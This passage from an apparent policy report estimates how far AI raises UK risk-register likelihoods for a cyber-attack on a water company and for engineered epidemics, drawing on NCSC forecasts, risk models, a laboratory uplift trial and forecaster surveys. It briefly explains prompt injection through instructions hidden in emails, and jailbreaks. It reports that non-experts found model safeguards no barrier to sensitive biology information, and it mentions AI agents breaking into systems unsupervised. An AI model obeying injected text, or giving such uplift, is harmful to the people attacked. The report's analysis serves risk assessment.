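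The baseline for measuring added risk can shift without anyone deciding to change it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a model with heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Once last year's AI models count as existing tools, a new model has heightened marginal risk only if it is more dangerous than they are.

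According to Williams and colleagues, the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force in October 2025 allowed them to relax safeguards if a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones. The companies reasoned that an attacker could use the competitor's model instead, so stricter safeguards on their own models would do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI added that it would keep its protections stronger than the competitor's and announce any change. Another argument for using marginal risk is that catastrophes are rare, which makes it easier to compare two models than to estimate the absolute risk from either.

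Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably, because a company may know too little about a competitor's model or safeguards. Two models with different strengths might also do more harm together than either could alone. Even if the companies are right, their argument is about what one company can achieve by being careful. A risk owner has to score the total chance of an attack, whoever made the model the attackers used, so the argument gives a government no reason to leave the accumulated increase out of a score.

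A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate every year as software, defences and criminal gangs change. It would be sensible for assessors to report both comparisons, using last year's models to show what is new and a fixed date to show how far the risk has risen. Neither comparison works for an event that could not happen without AI, such as an AI system escaping human control, because there is no earlier risk to compare it with.

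### Allowing for defenders and slow adoption

The calculation overstates AI's effect if it assumes that only attackers have AI. In the worked example, AI raised the chance of success against the control equipment from 0.1 to 0.3. If the water company also used AI to find and fix flaws, and that lowered the chance to 0.15, the risk would be 1.5 times the original instead of three times. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which language models extended the reach of a tool that finds bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs. Defences that already existed are part of the baseline, so an assessor shouldn't count them again. Improvements that the company would have made without AI shouldn't count towards AI's effect either.

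Attackers may also be slow to take up AI. Murray and colleagues ask their experts what a group could do with full access to a model, but not every group will use one. If only 30% of the attempts in the example came from groups that used AI at the third step, the average chance of success would be 5.8%, or 1.6 times the original. That share could rise quickly. The 2026 review found pre-packaged AI tools for sale in underground marketplaces, so a gang may not need to learn much about AI to benefit from it.

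Defenders can be slow as well. According to *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (US Government Accountability Office, 2024), the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated. If a water company takes three years to adopt a tool that criminals adopt in six months, AI could raise the risk in the meantime, even if it eventually helps the company more than the criminals. Such a gap is important in the UK's assessment because it covers malicious risks over a two-year period.

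### US assessments without likelihoods

An executive order of October 2023 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the sectors they oversee, such as water, energy and health care. The resulting 17 assessments were together one of the largest official attempts to assess what AI adds to infrastructure risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared them with six activities that it considered the basis of a sound assessment.

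All 17 agency assessments identified how their sector used AI or might use it, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce the risks. But ten did not link these precautions to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part. Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk, and none measured both how likely an event was and how much harm it would do. The assessments therefore lacked the numbers the agencies would have needed to rank the risks or estimate AI's effect.

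GAO reports several reasons. The agencies found 90 days too short and had little data on a technology whose uses kept changing. Most had also followed a Department of Homeland Security template that did not include likelihoods. The template had a wider scope than the UK method, covering attacks on AI systems and failures of AI design as well as attacks that use AI. An agency could estimate a baseline for a cyber-attack from past incidents, but would have much less evidence for the failure of a new kind of AI system.

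The department issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still didn't fully address likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this and planned to issue further guidance by 31 March 2025. It had not done so by February 2026, when it moved the estimated completion date to 31 March 2027. GAO lists the recommendation as open. The department says a wider review of federal preparedness and infrastructure policy has paused the work.

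The UK government has said little in public about the quality of its estimates. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 5 March but did not say whether current modelling was adequate. He said that the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, works to make such evaluation more rigorous.

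### Published percentages for floods

Planners who deal with flooding get far more help. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments* sets out how much planners and developers in England should add for climate change. For rivers, it gives allowances for the increase in peak flow in each local area, based on a range of projections. Half of the projections exceed the central allowance, 30% exceed the higher central allowance and 5% exceed the upper end allowance.

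The agency also tells developers in most areas at risk of river flooding to use the higher central allowance for essential infrastructure and the central allowance for most other buildings. For a "credible maximum scenario", which is broadly similar to the register's reasonable worst case, they use the upper end allowance.

The figures vary greatly between areas. *Peak river flow climate change allowances by management catchment* (2021) gives an upper-end increase in peak river flow of 105% by the 2080s for West Cornwall and the Fal. The central figure for Hull and East Riding is 20%, which officials originally published as 2% and later corrected. Anyone designing a flood defence in Hull could check the published figure, but outsiders cannot find a similar mistake in an unpublished estimate of AI's effect on cyber-attacks.

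The UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology generated the flood figures from national climate projections, according to the Environment Agency's *Climate Change Allowances*. Risk owners have no comparable shared projections for AI and attacks, but a government could publish a central and an upper estimate for each scenario and tell risk owners when to use each. For the invented water attack, the central estimate might be 1.6 times the baseline, assuming few attackers use AI, and the upper estimate six times. An owner scoring a reasonable worst case would then have a reason to choose one over the other, and critics could dispute a specific number. The government would have to revise these estimates far more often than the Environment Agency's sea-level allowances, which cover periods of about 30 years.

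## How much does AI add to cyber-attack scenarios?

In the register's scenario of a cyber-attack on a water company, malware in the control systems leaves the company unable to monitor or control its plant. A large population loses water and wastewater services, and some people fall ill or die, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has made the early stages of such an attack faster and cheaper, so the same attackers can try more often. There is much less evidence that AI makes it easier to reach and wreck the control equipment, which the scenario requires.

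### The stages of an attack on a water company

Attackers begin with reconnaissance, finding out which companies run which equipment, who works there and which computers they can reach from the internet. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for this. Attackers could always do this work by hand, so AI mainly saves them time and lets them study more companies. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman (2026) told US lawmakers that many new water systems end up online by default, without any business reason, which gives attackers more to find.

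Next, attackers need a flaw to exploit. Some flaws are publicly known, and the supplier has issued a fix that customers may not have installed. Others are *zero-days*, for which no fix exists. The NCSC expected AI to have its greatest effect on cyber-attacks at this stage. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their announcement, and the agency thought AI would almost certainly shorten that time further.

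For water companies, known flaws probably matter more than zero-days. Corman describes control equipment that is hard to update and, in some cases, no longer maintained. An attacker has little need for AI that discovers new flaws if a company's controllers still have old ones. Water officials may therefore learn less from the most impressive demonstrations of AI hacking than from evidence of how quickly criminals can use AI to exploit old flaws.

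Attackers get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee. AI can write fluent, personal messages in any language, but attackers often get into office networks without it, so it may not raise their success rate much at this stage. Companies also create a new way in when they connect AI to their systems. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that a company's AI assistant will read, such as an email. The NCSC thought it almost certain that the spread of AI through infrastructure gives attackers more to exploit. This raises the risk even from attackers who don't use AI.

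The attackers must then move from the office network to the one that runs the pumps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study of how to link AI test scores to risk, uses movement through a victim's systems as its example of a possible bottleneck, a step where attackers rarely succeed without a language model. If this step is a bottleneck at water companies, help from AI would add most to the risk here. According to Corman, all but a few cyber incidents at US water utilities have affected business systems such as billing. That might mean control networks are hard to reach, or only that most attackers wanted money and had no reason to go further.

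Finally, the attackers have to cause lasting disruption. Corman reports that in most public incidents that reached control systems, the attack ended before it caused significant harm or staff limited the damage by intervening manually. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff ran the water system by hand after an attack. AI might help an attacker understand an unfamiliar controller, but it can't prevent a crew from opening a valve by hand. That protection could weaken for reasons unrelated to AI, since some newer systems may have no manual backup and 57% of US water operators expect to retire within ten years.

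Some attackers have already completed the first few stages of an attack. In January 2024, US officials told Congress about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese military hacking group that had secretly gained access to American infrastructure. Corman notes that its targets included water facilities serving civilians. A group that already has this access gains little from AI that finds a way in, and whether it attacks depends mostly on political decisions. AI matters more for groups that want to attack but lack the skill or patience to gain such access.

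### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC published an assessment of AI's near-term effect on cyber threats in January 2024, according to its *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. Its May 2025 assessment updated that work and looked ahead to 2027. The agency drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic research, and considered only break-ins to computer systems, not uses of AI such as disinformation.

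The NCSC's analysts use the intelligence yardstick described earlier, on which "realistic possibility" means a 40–50% chance, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would continue to make parts of cyber-attacks more effective and efficient, but that judgement would be correct whether attackers became 5% or 500% more efficient, so it doesn't show how much AI adds.

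Some of its judgements are also conditional. The agency saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged behind or stayed the same. A risk owner who quoted this judgement without the condition would overstate the risk.

The NCSC also distinguished between attackers, because they differ in how much they can do with AI:

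| Attackers | What AI offers them | NCSC's judgement in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | its full potential in advanced operations | only they can achieve this in the near term |
| Skilled attackers who can adapt or build models | better ways to find and exploit zero-days | highly likely by 2027 |
| Skilled criminals | AI hacking tools to sell as a service, once they get around safeguards | highly likely to focus on this |
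| Most other groups | commercial and open-source models to use or repurpose | almost certain to focus on this |
| Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists | help with opportunistic information gathering and disruption | an improvement "from a low base" |

Novices might improve more than anyone else in relative terms and still be unable to take over a water company's controllers. Skilled criminals who sell tools could have a larger effect on the water scenario, since their customers would not need to be skilled.

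The agency also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. That judgement needs rechecking, since in 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems without any attacker directing them.

Official warnings became more urgent in 2026. In April, ministers and the NCSC told business leaders in an open letter that new models could do work "that previously required rare expertise", as IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) reports. In a June lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that in the year to May the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. He said the agency believed around 75% of these had links to states.

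Accounts of Horne's forecast in that lecture differ. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* states that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale. IT Pro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as calling such use of AI "highly likely". The direct quotation is probably the better guide to what he said. On the intelligence scale, "likely" means a 55–75% chance and "highly likely" means 80–90%, so anyone who uses the forecast in a risk assessment should check the original wording.

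In its annual report on 3 November, the NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that China was probably the state best equipped to carry out such AI-powered attacks. ITPro reports that Russian hackers were retraining open-source models for their own needs instead of building their own. Restrictions on commercial models would do little to stop people who run their own copies. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC puts much of the blame on organisations that had bought "tech on the cheap" and left old weaknesses for AI to find.

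The NCSC's forecast of 80–90% is compatible with the register's 5–25% chance of the water attack over a similar period, because the two figures describe different events. The NCSC's forecast covers ransomware attacks on any infrastructure sector, including energy, transport, food and finance, and an attack that locked a hospital's appointment system for a day might count. In the register's scenario, attackers must disable a water company's control systems badly enough that recovery takes months.

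Suppose there is an 85% chance of one AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure. If one in ten such attacks hits a water company, and one in five of those disables the control systems, the chance that AI-assisted ransomware causes the event in the register is 1.7%. The one-in-ten and one-in-five figures are invented, and a risk owner would need real estimates of both before using the NCSC's forecast to change the water score.

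### Test results and reported attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own. Researchers usually define length as the time a skilled person would need. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. In April, an executive at the security company Huntress put the institute's latest estimate at four months, in comments published by IT Security Guru.

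Small differences in doubling time have large effects over the two years the register covers. If AI can now complete tasks that take an expert one hour, in two years it could complete tasks that take about 8 hours if the doubling time is eight months, about 28 hours if it is five months, and 64 hours if it is four months. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last for two years, but a risk owner who relied on last year's rate could badly underestimate what attackers will soon be able to do.

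The length of task an AI system can complete matters for the water scenario because an attack consists of many connected steps. A system limited to short tasks needs a person to plan the attack and link the steps, while one that can work for longer needs less supervision. But the test tasks may not involve control equipment, and a real company may have staff who notice the intrusion.

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Some involved "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. The attackers used these to search for and exploit weaknesses in internet-connected systems. In some cases they disrupted services or compromised systems in ways that could support further attacks.

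The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro. The rise is steep, but without the underlying numbers it could mean six reports against five, or six hundred against five hundred. Organisations may also have been quicker to label attacks as AI-assisted after the agency's warnings. The figure is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have become more common, but it does not show how many of them would have happened without AI.

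The agency's description of the attacks is more useful than the count. According to IBTimes UK, it found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This supports a larger estimate in the register for the number of attempts, but gives less reason to raise the chance that any one attempt succeeds against a company that has fixed its known flaws.

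### A model of expected losses

Researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed the nine cyber scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. These range from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Two resemble the water entry. In both, attackers at the second-highest of five capability levels enter a small or large infrastructure facility through its office network, cross to the control systems and sabotage them.

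The researchers divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting in and avoiding detection. They keep the aims that the attackers must achieve for the attack to work. The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(step 1 | *B*) × P(step 2 | step 1, *B*) × … × P(step *n* | step *n* − 1, *B*)

Here *B* is the AI system's score on a relevant test, or the baseline without AI. Each term is the chance that attackers who completed the previous step complete the next one. This condition matters when attackers differ in skill. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, 50% of all attackers complete the second step, but 82% of those who completed the first do.

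The model also allows for different ways to complete a step. If one way into a network works 30% of the time and another, independent way works 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time, compared with at most 40% for an attacker who can try only one. AI could raise the risk here by making it easy enough to try both, even if it improves neither method.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. The nine considered only one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even that required 50 estimates from each specialist, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The researchers defined these levels with tasks from two tests. Cybench contains 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved each, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes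 that reward people for finding them.

To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. One human expert then reviewed its answers for implausible values. The results for infrastructure therefore depend heavily on the model's estimates of how useful AI is to hackers.

The estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used the best AI available in October 2025. It was much higher still when the AI could solve every task in both tests. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. AI helped most with getting into systems, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

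The result for final damage covers all nine scenarios, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the view that AI adds little at the end of a water attack. In a ransomware attack, the final damage can simply mean encrypting files, and AI could be very useful for that without helping anyone wreck a pump. A water official would want the result for the two infrastructure scenarios alone, preferably with estimates from people who know control systems.

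For the ransomware scenario, the nine specialists' and the language model's estimates of the chance of completing each step differed by 6% on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the model's infrastructure estimates are also lower than specialists' would be, they may be too low.

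Part of the reason the total is so uncertain is that a few extreme possibilities can dominate an average. To represent an expert's belief about a quantity, the researchers use a curve whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If attackers most likely make 2 attempts a year, but might make as few as 1 or as many as 15, the average is 4. Raising the highest value to 27 would raise the average to 6, even though the most likely value would still be 2. Experts who can imagine very many AI-assisted attacks therefore strongly influence expected losses.

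Some of the experts also seem to have found the task confusing. One gave a figure with AI about a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The models have other limits for a national risk assessment. They cover only economic losses, so they can't estimate the illness and deaths in the water scenario. The researchers also left out attacks on infrastructure by hobbyists, which they considered unrealistic. Corman, by contrast, expects AI to dramatically increase the number of people who can disrupt water systems, including individuals and groups seeking money or influence. If he is right, the models omit the people through whom AI would add the most risk.

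*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that cyber risk is also hard to model because an attack on one system can spread to connected ones. The effects of an attack on a water system would spread too, because hospitals can't work for long without water. A model of losses at one facility would miss much of that harm.

The results are also going out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every five months, it grew about sixfold between October 2025 and November 2026. The researchers can update the estimates with new test scores, but only until AI solves every task in the tests.

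### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model to search their own systems for flaws. According to Corman, none of those companies made industrial control systems, so the makers of water companies' controllers did not get the same head start as software companies.

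After a flaw is found, the manufacturer still has to write a fix and the water company has to install it, possibly on equipment that it can't easily switch off. Corman adds that many flaws may be in open-source components built into controllers, and that people often have a poor understanding of which products contain those components. An attacker needs to find only one company that hasn't installed the fix. AI could therefore help make office software safer while control equipment falls further behind.

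The NCSC expected this kind of gap. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and thought a large proportion of systems would almost certainly fall behind those that keep up with AI-assisted attacks. ITPro reports that the UK government is spending £70 million on a centre to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Whether that lowers the risk to water companies will depend on how quickly they can act on what the centre finds.

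Tests of AI hacking can also exaggerate the threat if they leave out active defenders. Researchers may test whether a model can link many steps together by letting it attack a practice network. If nobody is monitoring that network, the model can make easily detected mistakes and try again. At a real company, the same mistakes might alert staff, who could disconnect the control systems. The UK has both well-monitored and poorly monitored companies, and tests without defenders are a better guide to attacks on the poorly monitored ones.

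Even a successful break-in may not cause physical damage, but some have. Eastern Eye reports that in October 2026 hackers changed the refrigeration controls in French supermarkets, which pushed some units above 50°C and forced the shops to throw food away. In December 2025, attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy grid. Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028* reports that the UK and EU member states blamed Russia's security service, and that up to 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded.

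Neither account describes a role for AI, so the two attacks are better evidence about the baseline than about what AI adds. They show that some attackers already want to cause physical disruption and can sometimes do it. They are also a reason to look closely at the later stages of an attack, where even modest help might benefit an attacker who wants to cause damage.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

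On 27 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took online services down after an apparent cyber-attack (Kelly, 2026, *DWP cyber attack*). People could not make new benefit claims online or update existing ones, though regular payments continued. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack.

Prime Minister Burnham's stated evidence that AI enabled the DWP cyber-attack was "the speed and nature of the activity we observed when the attack became apparent", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). IT Pro calls the attack "AI-fuelled" without qualification, while IBTimes UK reports that it "appeared" to have been enabled by AI and warns readers not to mistake the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding. The prime minister's office was more cautious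 than he was, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026).

ThreatRoundup adds that the government had not explained how the attackers got in, what AI did or which agency had concluded that they used it. The government had not named a suspect either. On the day Burnham spoke, Cyprus Mail reported that the department was working with the NCSC to understand the cause.

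Speed is reasonable but weak evidence that attackers used AI. The NCSC had just identified it as one of the main features of recent AI-assisted attacks, so a very fast attack fits the pattern. But hackers have long used ordinary programs to scan networks and try thousands of passwords automatically. Investigators could make a stronger case with records of an AI system choosing its next step in response to what it found, or with an AI company's logs of the attackers using its model.

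Even proof that the attackers used AI would not show that they needed it, since they might have got in through an old flaw that any competent hacker could have exploited. Until investigators establish whether the attackers needed AI, the attack is good evidence that government systems are vulnerable, but risk owners can't use it to estimate how much AI adds to the chance of another one.

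## How much does AI add to biological scenarios?

People with no training in biology can answer questions about it far better with AI than with an internet search. Models from mid-2025 made much less measurable difference to whether such people could do the laboratory work. Forecasters who convert findings like these into risk mostly expect a capable enough AI to multiply a small yearly risk by two to seven. They disagree far more about the size of that risk without AI.

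### Which entries AI could affect

A deliberate attack, a laboratory accident and a pandemic could all infect large numbers of people, but the UK assesses them separately. The UK Government's 2026 guide has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Local emergency planners at Staffordshire Prepared (2026) also list an "accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen". The pandemic entry does not specify the origin of its unknown pathogen.

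Official texts connect AI with the first two of these events. The clearest statement is in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the new register. It concludes that rapid advances in AI, DNA sequencing, DNA synthesis and laboratory robots give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost, which makes accidental misuse more likely and gives hostile actors new opportunities to pursue biological weapons. It attributes natural threats to climate change, conflict and changing contact between people and animals, and does not mention AI as a cause.

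The government attributes the added risk to several technologies together, so a risk owner can't tell from this report how much of it comes from AI. The UK Government also lists engineering biology as a chronic risk separate from AI. An owner who adds the effects of both could count an AI tool for designing organisms twice.

AI could still indirectly make a pandemic more likely, since an attack or accident might start one. It could also make a pandemic less harmful. The UK government reports that a University of Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, and that health officials use AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people.

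History is little help in estimating the baseline likelihood of a biological attack. In *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from an older web version of the register, UK government officials judged terrorists more likely to use knives, vehicles or home-made bombs. They noted that the UK had never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN incident and described two smaller ones, the poisonings of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 and Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018. The poisoners used a radioactive substance on Litvinenko and a nerve agent on the Skripals, so neither case shows how often anyone tries to use a pathogen.

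### Why knowledge is only one constraint

Deliberately starting an epidemic would take much more than information. A person would also need materials, somewhere to work, practical skill and enough time to finish before anyone noticed. They would also have to want to do it, and very few people do.

Practical skill is hard to get from a chatbot because much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by watching and practising and can't easily put into words. A biologist may recognise unhealthy cells at a glance without being able to explain how. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that AI's uplift in biology is difficult to measure, partly because of tacit knowledge and partly because biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place.

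These constraints weaken the link between knowledge and risk because people who lack one of the things they need tend to lack others too. A trained virologist already has the knowledge, while a layperson who gets it from AI usually still has no practical skill, no laboratory and no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. AI therefore gives the most new knowledge to the people least able to use it. It adds the most risk when someone lacks only information or advice.

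Tests of knowledge alone can give a very different impression from tests of practical work. Scale AI, an AI company, reports a trial in which non-experts attempted biology tasks entirely on computers. Those with AI were about four times as accurate overall as those with only the internet. They did better on nearly all the tasks and beat specialists on several. Nearly 90% of those with AI said the models' safeguards posed no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information.

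### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked individually on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease.

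The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

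The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, so there is no sign in this trial that AI helped more people complete all three tasks.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not rule out a substantial increase either. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to about 17%.

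Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

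The AI group did get further before failing. A larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded more often (69%, against 55% of the internet group) and finished about six days sooner. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners mainly need to see how someone else does the work.

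This pattern could lead to more laboratory accidents. If AI leads more beginners to start difficult work and get partway through it, some might handle dangerous material without the skill to contain it, even if the number who finish does not rise. The trial did not measure accidents, and apparently no other experiment has.

Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so even the few who succeeded may not have managed a complete project alone. But the trial may understate AI's help, because two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and models have improved since. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

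No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 Anthropic study in which some biologists with doctorates used its models and others had only the internet. On written tasks, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and the others 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable. This is evidence that AI helps experts with written tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues studied beginners doing laboratory work.

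### What forecasters expect

A trial can measure skill, but how often skilled people would cause an epidemic still has to be estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each with a stated level of AI capability.

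The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for the year. This rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Over the UK's two-year window for malicious risks, these figures correspond to about 0.6% and 3%, which would raise the likelihood score from 2 to 3 on the UK scale. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters considered accidents as well as attacks, and an epidemic on this scale might have little effect on the UK.

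In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with two safeguards. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Major economies would have to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

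The UK has only partly put these safeguards in place. The government has issued guidance on DNA screening and plans to decide over the next year whether to make it legally binding. A risk owner who used the 0.4% figure today would be assuming safeguards that the UK does not yet require.

The condition for the 1.5% forecast has already been met. Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. However, a later survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%.

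For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people in connection with the Hong trial: 30 *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Although AI had passed the virology test by then, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels contained different people and considered slightly different events, but the second result suggests that forecasters change their estimates less when AI actually achieves a high test score than when they imagine it doing so.

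The 77 forecasters also predicted the trial's results before they knew them. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists overestimated both figures the most. Forecasters in this field have therefore underestimated how well AI does on tests and overestimated how well novices do with its help.

Learning the results changed their view of the overall risk only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them left theirs unchanged.

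Parry and colleagues also asked the panel about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the panel expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk. That is plausible if much of the baseline risk comes from states and established laboratories, which do not depend on beginners.

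The forecasters' disagreement about the baseline is much larger than the effect they attribute to AI. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Even a department that agreed with all of them that AI doubles the risk would have no good basis for choosing a likelihood score.

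### Righetti's method

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the problem into parts, much like the general calculation described earlier. It covers one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It leaves out attacks by states and attacks with agents such as anthrax. Righetti is also a senior author of the Hong trial.

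He starts with two abilities a future AI might have. An "AI Lab Coach" would enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza, as measured in a randomised trial. An "AI Ops Coach" would help people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Both definitions are specific enough to test a model against.

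Righetti then estimates six quantities:

1. how many people there are with a given level of training;
2. what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
3. how likely they would be to get past the police and other obstacles;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people an epidemic would kill.

The first five values give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth converts this into expected deaths. He bases the values on past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. The table gives his main estimates with and without the two coaches. These estimates come from a simulation like the one used for cyber risks, so multiplying them does not give the exact result.

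| Estimate | Without the AI coaches | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| STEM graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

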